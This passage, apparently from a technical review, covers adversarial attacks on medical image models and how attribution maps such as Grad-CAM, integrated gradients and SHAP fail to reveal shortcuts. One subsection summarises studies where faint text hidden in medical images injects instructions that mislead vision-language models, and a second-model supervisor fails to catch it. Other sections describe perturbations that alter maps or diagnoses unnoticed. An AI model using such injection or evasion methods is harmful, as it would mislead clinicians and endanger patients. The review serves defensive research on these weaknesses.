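The paper's text presents the results more favourably than its tables do. The text gives the best earlier attack on GPT-5 a combined score of 0.225, which the new attack's 0.408 nearly doubles. But the main table lists an earlier attack at 0.330, which makes the improvement about 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best earlier score is 0.274 in the text and 0.320 in the table. The paper also defines the combined score as the geometric mean of the GPT-4 score and the image similarity, but the tabulated values are simply the product of the two.

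The text also mentions seven types of image but names six, and the ultrasound results label the columns for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted" without explanation. Small differences between models or versions therefore deserve little weight, though none of these discrepancies shows that the attack failed.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also judged the attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the altered answers 3.94 on average for misleading content and the images 3.5 for quality. A quality score of 3 means that the changes are noticeable but the image is still interpretable, and 5 means that it looks the same as the original. The interns apparently noticed at least some of the perturbations, which Ghosh and colleagues call imperceptible. With a limit of 4/255, the changes would have been fainter, and the average GPT-4 score for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to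 0.43.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering are inherently more resistant, because the attack had less effect on MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is possible, since reasoning lets a model check its initial interpretation against the rest of the image. But these models also differ from the others in size, training data and the network that processes the image, so the perturbation may have transferred less well to them. Comparing the same model with reasoning turned on and off would be more informative. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent ones tested.

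For conventional classification, Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on 100 chest X-rays and counted an attack as successful if the predicted class was wrong. The success rate for BioMedLlama-Vision was above 90%. They do not report how often the models misclassified the unaltered X-rays, so it is hard to tell how many of these errors the attack caused.

### Text hidden in medical images

Vision-language models can read text, so an attacker can use words instead of computing a pattern of pixels. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places words in the model's input, and the model treats them as instructions or as information about the case. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) studied such attacks on models that interpret images of cancer patients.

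*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) summarises results in which text placed in the images misled leading models across six types of medical imaging. Some of the text had such low contrast that a person could easily overlook it. Using a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not solve the problem for three of the four models. This is unsurprising because the supervisor examined the same image and could read the same words.

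Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a written instruction should affect the diagnosis through its meaning, so the effect should persist when the font or position changes, as long as the model can still read the text. Replacing the words with meaningless letters of the same size and contrast would test this. If the diagnosis still changed, the model would be reacting to the presence of text, much as a classifier reacts to a corner label.

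Researchers have since found related weaknesses in other areas of medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examined models that advise surgeons, and other studies cover skin images and microscope images of tissue. According to *Coupled or Independent?*, the misleading text in the microscope study's images was there by accident.

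## How attribution maps assign a prediction to image regions

People who suspect that a classifier reacted to a corner label or a designed patch often start with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its part in the prediction. The main methods define that score differently, so their maps of the same prediction can disagree even when each is correct.

| Method | What a high score means | Access needed | Baseline value |
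|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A slight change of brightness here would move the output a lot | Gradients | None |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel accounts for much of the difference between the output for the image and for a baseline image | Gradients | A whole image, often black |
| Grad-CAM | The features at this position raise the score of the chosen class | Gradients and one layer's feature maps | None, but a feature value of zero counts as absence |
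| Occlusion | Hiding this region alone lowers the output | Outputs only | Usually zero |
| RISE | The output tends to be high when this region is visible | Outputs only | Zero |
| SHAP | Revealing this region raises the output, on average over combinations of the other regions | Outputs only, though some versions use the network's internals | Values from other images, or a fixed value |

### Gradients along a path

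An input-gradient map shows |∂z/∂xᵢ|, the size of the change in the logit z per unit change in the brightness of pixel i, for a very small change. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the areas that distinguish a class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the absolute value hides the direction of the effect. A pixel that supports the diagnosis can therefore look the same as one that counts against it.

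The gradient can also be zero at the pixel that caused the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. If x were the brightness of a corner letter, the letter would be missing from the map even though it had produced the whole output.

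Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this was usually accurate to within 5%.

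The attributions have signs. In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the edges of the lesions received positive scores and their interiors negative ones.

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that already has its baseline value gets a score of zero, whatever its role in the prediction. With a black baseline, the black air of a pneumothorax therefore gets little attribution. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues describe this problem in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) and recommend using a generated, healthy-looking version of the same patient's image as the baseline.

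The mathematical arguments for integrated gradients do not settle which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they themselves prove uniqueness from different sets of properties. The user still has to supply the baseline in these proofs.

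### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's feature maps instead of its pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each feature k, the average gradient of the class logit y over all Z cells of that feature's map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(c), with the sum taken over the cells c

The score of each cell is then

L(c) = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ(c)), with the sum taken over the features k

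Aₖ(c) is the value of feature k in cell c. The final ReLU removes every cell whose features count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted to locate the object the class names, and reasoned that negative areas probably belonged to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, their maps located the object less well.

The maps are coarse. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which gives a 7 by 7 map in which each value covers a square 32 pixels wide. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the image, so the smooth heatmap a doctor sees is made from only 49 values.

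### Hiding parts of the image

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE and SHAP, all remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The methods differ in what they put in place of the removed part, which output they measure and how they turn the measurements into a score.

Occlusion hides one region R of the image x at a time and scores the region by how much the model's output z falls, which is z(x) − z(x with R hidden). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this method to find the important parts of a scene.

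RISE hides many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by N random masks and average the outputs for the masks that leave pixel i visible:

S(i) ≈ (1/(pN)) Σ f(x ⊙ Mₘ) × Mₘ(i), with the sum taken over the masks m

Mₘ(i) is 1 if mask m shows pixel i and 0 if it hides it, p is the probability that a mask shows the pixel, and ⊙ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel. Masking every pixel independently could act like an adversarial perturbation, so Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a small grid, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it at random. The method doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it has to run the network many times. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, used 4,000 masks drawn on an 8 by 8 grid.

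The hidden areas may be grey rather than black. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masks applied after preprocessing set pixels to zero in the preprocessed image. If preprocessing has subtracted the average brightness, zero means average grey.

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a reward among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced it as a common framework for six earlier methods. For an image divided into n regions, the score of region r is

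φᵣ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {r}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of regions other than r, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the output when only those regions are visible. The result is the average change in the output when region r is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed one by one. Twenty regions have about a million combinations, so programs use a sample.

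SHAP and occlusion give different scores when an image contains two cues and either is enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the collapsed lung, the drain or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either cue alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. SHAP averages each cue's effect over the orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a score of 0.5. If the classifier required both cues, occlusion would give each a score of 1, and SHAP would still give each 0.5.

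Integrated gradients can divide the credit differently from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

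A well-known theorem states that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three reasonable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function v, which means deciding what replaces the hidden regions.

### A corner cell that Grad-CAM removes

For a network that ends in average pooling, Grad-CAM's weighted sum in each cell is that cell's contribution to the logit. In the 49-cell pooling example, four lesion cells score 10 each, and a corner artefact that scores −20 changes the diagnosis to "no disease". Each lesion cell contributes 10/49 = 0.204 to the logit, the corner contributes −20/49 = −0.408, and the other cells contribute 0.

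The ReLU then sets the corner to 0, so the map for "disease" shows only the lesion and is identical to the map for the image without the artefact. A doctor who compared the two maps would see the lesion highlighted in both and couldn't tell from them why the classifier's diagnosis changed.

The corner appears in the map for "healthy". In a classifier with a single logit, the score for "healthy" is −z, so every contribution changes sign. The lesion cells become negative and disappear, and the corner, now at +0.408, is the only highlighted cell. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this reversal of the gradients as a counterfactual form of Grad-CAM. If the classifier has separate logits for "disease" and "healthy", an artefact may lower the first without raising the second, and the "healthy" map can miss the artefact too. The map should then use the difference between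 the two logits, which decides the diagnosis.

Leaving out the ReLU gives a signed map, which shows both parts at once. Its 49 values sum to 0.408, and subtracting the constant 0.5 gives the logit, −0.092.

Methods that hide regions can also show the corner's effect. If hiding a cell sets its score to 0, occlusion and SHAP both give the lesion as a whole +0.816 and the corner −0.408. RISE instead scores a region by the average logit when that region is visible, so an irrelevant region does not score 0. If each region is visible half the time, the lesion scores 0.112, an irrelevant region −0.296 and the corner −0.500. The corner has the lowest score on the map, but a colour scale that emphasises high values can make it look like ordinary background.

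In the other version of the example, the artefact instead weakens the lesion cells from 10 to 6, and none of the three Grad-CAM maps shows where the artefact is. The "disease" map shows the lesion, the "healthy" map is blank and the signed map has no negative cells. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1, which also hides the fall from 10 to 6.

Comparing the image with an unmarked copy shows that the artefact changes the logit by 0.408 in the first version and 0.327 in the second. Subtracting one signed Grad-CAM map from the other would show a change at the corner in the first version but over the lesion in the second, because the map shows where the features changed, not which pixels changed them. Integrated gradients with the unmarked copy as the baseline would attribute the whole difference to the artefact's pixels in both versions, because no other pixels differ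 from the baseline.

### The share of attribution inside the diagnostic region

Researchers often reduce a map to a single number, the share of attribution that falls inside the diagnostic region R:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over the pixels in R ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values in a measure of this kind because it evaluates where a method places its scores, not their direction. In the first version of the 49-cell example, all three maps describe the same prediction, but the share is 100% in the "disease" map, 67% in the signed map and 0% in the "healthy" map.

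The baseline can change the share as well. Geiger and colleagues computed integrated gradients for diseased images with several baselines, leaving the classifiers unchanged. The average share inside the marked disease was:

| Baseline | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8% | 35% |
| White | 10% | 16% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 13% | 19% |
| Random noise | 6% | 18% |
| 50 random training images | 8% | 25% |
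| Generated healthy version | 15% | 40% |

Geiger and colleagues take the higher shares as a sign that healthy baselines give better maps. But these baselines can also hide artefacts. If the generator removes the disease but leaves a corner letter unchanged, the letter matches the baseline and gets a score of zero, however strongly the classifier relies on it.

A low share of attribution inside the diagnostic region may mean that the classifier relies on an artefact, but there are other possible causes. The region may be so small that even randomly scattered scores would fall mostly outside it. The classifier may use legitimate context, such as the position of the heart. The map may also be too coarse for the lesion. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) includes skin photographs in which Grad-CAM's highlights spread to healthy skin, fine hairs and uneven lighting. Grad-CAM's cells are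 much larger than a hair, so a highlight over a hair does not establish that the classifier used it. When the classifier does use something outside the region, a low share is correct. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road. A map that highlights the road is then accurate but scores badly against a box around the car.

A high share is no guarantee either, as the "disease" map with its 100% shows. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* reports that 95.6% of its classifier's attention falls on the lesion, and concludes that the diagnostic evidence is highly centred there. That conclusion would need a further test, such as changing the surrounding skin and measuring the effect on the diagnosis. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) used Grad-CAM maps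 of 242 individual slices from head scans to compare two ways of processing noisy slices. One method's maps always had the lower share inside the lesion, but at two of the five noise levels their highest point fell inside the lesion more often. By contrast with the first paper, this one treats its figures as descriptive and not as evidence of causes.

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well a related measure reflects what a network uses. Their two networks used heart ultrasound videos to estimate the fraction of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They measured the share of each map's highlighted area that lay inside the ventricle and divided it by the share for random maps. They then replaced the ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the scan and compared the effect with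 that of replacing an area of the same size.

| | VideoMAE (transformer) | R(2+1)D (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to random maps | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to a control area | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cases where replacing neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area moved the prediction | 62% | 13% |

Overlap differed by 18% between the two networks, but reliance on the ventricle differed by a factor of three. Within each network, overlap also poorly predicted the cases in which the ventricle mattered (AUC 0.52 for the transformer and 0.67 for the convolutional network).

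The comparison between the networks is not entirely fair, because Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for one and a different attribution method for the other. Their replacement also kept the ventricle's approximate brightness, so a network that relied only on a dark area in the right place would appear not to use the ventricle. The AUCs, which do not depend on this comparison, are the stronger evidence against treating a share as a measure of reliance.

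### Attribution of the attack itself

All these maps explain an output, whereas *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains how easily an attacker can change it. The method divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, allows only a set of regions S to change, and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong class. The size of that perturbation is c(S).

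Allowing more regions to change usually lowers the attack cost c(S), where S is the set of regions that may change. Shapley values divide this reduction among the regions. Region r's share is the average of c(S) − c(S ∪ {r}) over sets S that exclude r, weighted as in SHAP. An attack is impossible if no pixel may change, so Wang and colleagues surround the image with a narrow border that the attacker can always change.

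Suppose a perturbation needs a size of 10 to change the diagnosis if only the border may be altered, 4 if the lesion may be altered too, 6 if the border and background may be altered, and 3 if all three may be. Adding the lesion reduces the required size by 10 − 4 = 6 if it is added before the background and by 6 − 3 = 3 if it is added after, so its attribution is the average, 4.5. The background's attribution is the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5. Together they account for the full reduction of 7. For an attack outside the diagnostic region, the most useful figure is the 6 required when the lesion is protected, because it shows that the attacker can still change the diagnosis but needs a perturbation twice as large as when the whole image may be altered.

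Wang and colleagues tested three networks on photographs of everyday objects, birds, dogs and faces. They compared attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation with attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. In a face photograph, the attack that limits the largest pixel change spread its changes almost evenly over the image, including the background, but the changes that lowered the attack's objective function were mainly in the face. The amount of change in a region is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the attack.

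The two kinds of attack produced fairly similar regional attributions, with average similarity scores between 0.68 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical maps. The amounts of change were less similar, scoring between 0.47 and 0.67. Two unrelated maps with evenly spread values would score about 0.5, so the amounts of change were often hardly more alike than chance. Each average came from only 10 images.

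A second experiment measured how parts of a perturbation work together. The reward for a set of altered pixels is how much it raises the wrong class's logit relative to the correct one's. Wang and colleagues computed the Shapley value of a group of pixels treated as a single player, then subtracted the sum of the pixels' separate Shapley values. The difference is positive when the pixels reinforce one another and negative when they interfere. The researchers divided each perturbation into components by repeatedly merging neighbours that interacted strongly.

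The components often did not match visible objects. One covered a girl's neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious connection. In normally trained networks, 56% to 69% of the components lay mainly on the object, compared with 79% to 90% in networks trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained networks also had more components that mainly lowered the correct class's score rather than raising the wrong class's. Li, Wang and Zhang (2021), from the same research group, report in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* that attacks mainly affected later-layer regional features that were already unreliable guides to the correct class.

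We can learn little about distant backgrounds from these percentages, because Wang and colleagues cropped every photograph to a box around the object. To save computation, they also measured interactions only between neighbouring parts, so their experiment could not have detected a corner patch that works by reinforcing changes over a lesion. None of their images were medical. A medical version could use the diagnostic region and several background areas as the players, but it would need a new attack for every combination it samples.

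The regions that support a diagnosis can differ from those where small changes would alter it. Integrated gradients and occlusion, when used with a black baseline, give a black corner of an X-ray a score of zero because replacing black with black has no effect. But if the gradient there is large, an attacker may be able to change the diagnosis by brightening those pixels slightly. A lesion can supply most of the evidence and still be hard to attack if only large changes to it weaken the network's response. Even removing the evidence for a class may not change the prediction. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, note that neutralising only the pixels that favour a class can leave a gap that still shows their pattern. Their attack therefore also strengthens the pixels that count against the class.

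## Where attribution maps mislead

An attribution method produces a map for any network, even one with random weights, so a convincing map is weak evidence of what a classifier uses. Researchers have therefore tested these methods in cases where they already know part of the right answer.

### Maps that barely depend on the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change substantially. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network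 trained on the correct labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation did not. This method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU. Its maps barely changed however many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. On an X-ray, such a map could outline the ribs, a drain and a corner letter whether or not the classifier used them.

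Integrated gradients maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network's layers had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed attributions fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and the gradients are random but of similar size everywhere. A white letter of brightness 1.0 then gets five times as much attribution per pixel as lung tissue of brightness 0.2, although the network has learned nothing about letters.

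These experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In 2021, Arun and colleagues ran similar tests on medical images. They also examined how well maps located abnormalities and whether separately trained networks produced consistent maps. Passing the randomisation tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong place.

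### Maps that miss the abnormality

Localisation benchmarks compare attribution maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point lies inside the outline. Intersection over union, another common measure, divides the area shared by the highlight and the outline by the total area they cover together. Saporta and colleagues published such a benchmark for chest X-rays in 2022, and researchers still use its outlines, known as CheXlocalize.

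Results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked the lesion's core. By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean intersection over union of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung images, and a pointing-game score of 0.91. With the maps, three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the images about 25% faster. However, they always saw each scan without the map first, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

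It is easier for an attribution map to look plausible than to be accurate. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. The chest fills most of a chest X-ray, so many inaccurate maps would also meet this criterion. The clinicians noticed attention to artefacts in 9% of the maps. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review excluded any images in which an artefact had caused an error.

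Saliency maps can also stop matching medical criteria when the images come from a different source. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined glaucoma classifiers. On glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset, most maps emphasised the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. On images from other sources, the classifiers were less accurate and the maps no longer matched these criteria, even where accuracy fell only slightly.

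A radiologist's outline marks the disease, not the evidence the network relied on, so it cannot show whether a map that misses the lesion is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to depend on an artefact they have added themselves.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all training images of one class. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. The researchers checked whether a network had learned the artefact as a shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the artefact's class, they counted the network as relying on it.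 They used networks for which less than 10% switched, for every artefact, as normal controls.

They then compared maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0. The results for bone age with the hospital tag were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
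|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with added random noise. All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also, to some extent, when the network ignored it. The plain gradient's scores in these two cases were 0.65 and 0.56, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background shortcut.

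The last row of the table represents a user who has not thought of the tag and examines only images without one. Three of the methods have low scores, which means the two networks' maps looked different. This difference would not help much in practice, because the user usually has no normal network to compare against, and no map can highlight a tag that is absent from the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among people who had been warned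 and who saw scores for named concepts, including the artefact, instead of a map.

A year later, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, obtained better results with other methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the diseased training images. They evaluated the maps only on test images in which the artefact changed the predicted class, so they knew that the classifier had used it. Their main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that ranked in the top 10% of the map.

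SHAP performed best among the five methods that can explain an ordinary classifier. It was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the vertical lines. SHAP scores whole segments of the image, and a single segment can cover a small tag but not a long, thin line. Only Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on a map it first produces for each disease, highlighted the lines in a form that people could easily interpret. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on an artefact.

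The measure is biased towards small artefacts. If an artefact covers 20% of the image, at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%, so even a perfect map scores no more than 0.5. Sun and colleagues also knew where to look, whereas the users in the 2022 study did not suspect an artefact. The two studies are compatible because SHAP may highlight a tag that the classifier uses, and the reader may still not recognise the tag as a problem.

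### Maps that change while the diagnosis stays the same

An attacker can target the map instead of the diagnosis. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, searched for a perturbation that lowered the scores of the pixels that the original map ranked highest. The perturbation could change each pixel by at most 2/255, and they accepted it only if the predicted class stayed the same. They also tested ordinary image defects. For a ResNet-50 that classified skin photographs, the structural similarity between the maps before and after each change was:

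| Change to the image | Accuracy afterwards | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed perturbation | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, was stable when the contrast fell but not under the designed perturbation. SmoothGrad's scores hardly depended on the type of change. Repetto and colleagues consider it the most robust method for convolutional networks, but the random noise it adds may cause part of the difference between its maps. Computing two maps of the same unaltered photograph would show how large that part is.

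Compression also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, and speckle noise lowered it to 0.73. In those tests, some maps presumably changed because the prediction changed, as they should. A changed map can also be accurate when the predicted class stays the same. For example, a perturbation could lower the logit from 3.0 to 0.4 and make the classifier rely on other pixels, which would change an accurate map.

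For vision transformers, how much the attribution maps changed depended heavily on the attribution method. On chest X-rays of children, the designed perturbations left AttnLRP maps almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.92 for a standard transformer. For the same network, the similarity of LibraGrad maps was only 0.27.

Repetto and colleagues also describe two earlier attacks. One left the prediction unchanged but made the map match an image chosen by the attacker. The other changed a medical classifier's diagnosis while keeping the map similar to the original. A map that still highlights the lesion therefore does not rule out a perturbation elsewhere in the image.

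### Maps compared with the effect of hiding patches

In *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether maps from medical vision-language models identify the parts of a chest X-ray that affect the answer. They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions. They asked each model whether a given finding was present. They then covered one square of a 16 by 16 grid over the image with grey, ran the model again and recorded how far the margin between the possible answers moved. Repeating this for all 256 squares produced a map of each square's measured effect.

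They compared this map with six kinds of attribution map using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the squares in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlations with the size of the measured effect were:

| Method | Original model | Fine-tuned in 5 layers | Fine-tuned in all 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
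| Attention combined across layers | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Gradient × attention | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.28 | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| RISE | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Four of the six methods tended to give slightly higher scores to squares that mattered less. But the correlations were weak, and their negative sign may be specific to the dataset. On a second collection of X-rays, the correlations for attention weights were between +0.05 and +0.06. It is safer to conclude that the maps did not track the measured effects than that they reversed them.

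RISE failed differently, producing nearly uniform maps. The models' outputs barely changed under random masking, so the averages from which RISE computes its scores were almost equal. Using up to 1,500 masks did not help. Perhaps the models relied mainly on the question once much of the X-ray was hidden, so revealing one more square made little difference.

A positive correlation between a model's attention map and the map of measured effects can be misleading. For LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, the correlation was +0.14, but the model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Both maps therefore described an image that the model hardly used.

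In this test, as in any occlusion test, hiding one square of a lesion has no effect if the rest of the lesion is enough for the diagnosis. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried fills other than grey and never found a positive correlation for MedGemma on the first dataset, but they report these correlations only for vision-language models. It is hard to say how high a good map would score without running the same test on a classifier whose maps are known to be accurate.

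The paper also compares two conventional classifiers' attribution maps with radiologists' outlines, but the difference between these classifiers and the vision-language models is less clear than the paper suggests. On CheXlocalize, 21.4% of the attribution in the best vision-language maps fell inside the outlines, compared with 20.9% for Grad-CAM maps from a DenseNet trained on chest X-rays.

### Unfamiliar images and inpainting

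Hiding part of an image also creates a picture unlike those in the training data. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, illustrate the problem using a classifier that separates two groups of points by two features. Training determines the boundary between the groups only where there are data, and elsewhere the boundary depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Replacing the second feature with zero moves the points into an area without data, where half of them end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so the second feature appears essential even though the first is enough to tell the groups apart.

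When a grey square on an X-ray changes the output, the classifier may be reacting to the unfamiliar square rather than to the missing tissue. Blur and noise can also look like disease on medical images. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) compare the result to an adversarial attack in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*.

Retraining the classifier on images with hidden parts ensures that it has seen such images before testing. But if the attribution method selects different pixels for each class, the retrained classifier can learn the diagnosis from the position of the hidden parts. Qin and colleagues give an example in which a retrained network reached 72% accuracy from a single visible pixel in an irrelevant area, because the pixel's position revealed the class.

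Inpainting fills a removed part of an image with plausible tissue. Major and colleagues trained a network on healthy mammograms to reconstruct missing areas from their surroundings. Its filters use only the known pixels and adjust for how many there are, so the missing area shrinks with each layer until it disappears. They then searched for the smallest smooth region that lowered the classifier's score for a mass when replaced with healthy-looking tissue.

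The classifier's AUC was 0.89 on the original mammograms and 0.88 after random patches of healthy tissue were inpainted, so inpainting alone barely affected its performance. Inpainting the masses lowered the AUC to 0.83. A follow-up study, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), found a smaller fall, from 0.89 to 0.86.

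An AUC of 0.83 is still far above chance, possibly because the random holes removed only part of each mass. The classifier could also have used differences in how the two sets of mammograms were processed as a shortcut, since the ones with masses came from a curated version of the collection that supplied the healthy ones.

The resulting maps were compact, covering about 2% of the breast on average, but not especially precise. In images of 576 by 448 pixels, their highlighted areas were on average 137 pixels from the centre of the annotated mass. The distance was 144 to 200 pixels for an older method related to Grad-CAM and 163 to 166 pixels for the input gradient.

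Inpainting can hide an artefact outside the diagnostic region, as the generated healthy baselines for integrated gradients can, because an inpainting network trained on X-rays that all have a letter in the corner may draw a new letter there.

### The impossibility result

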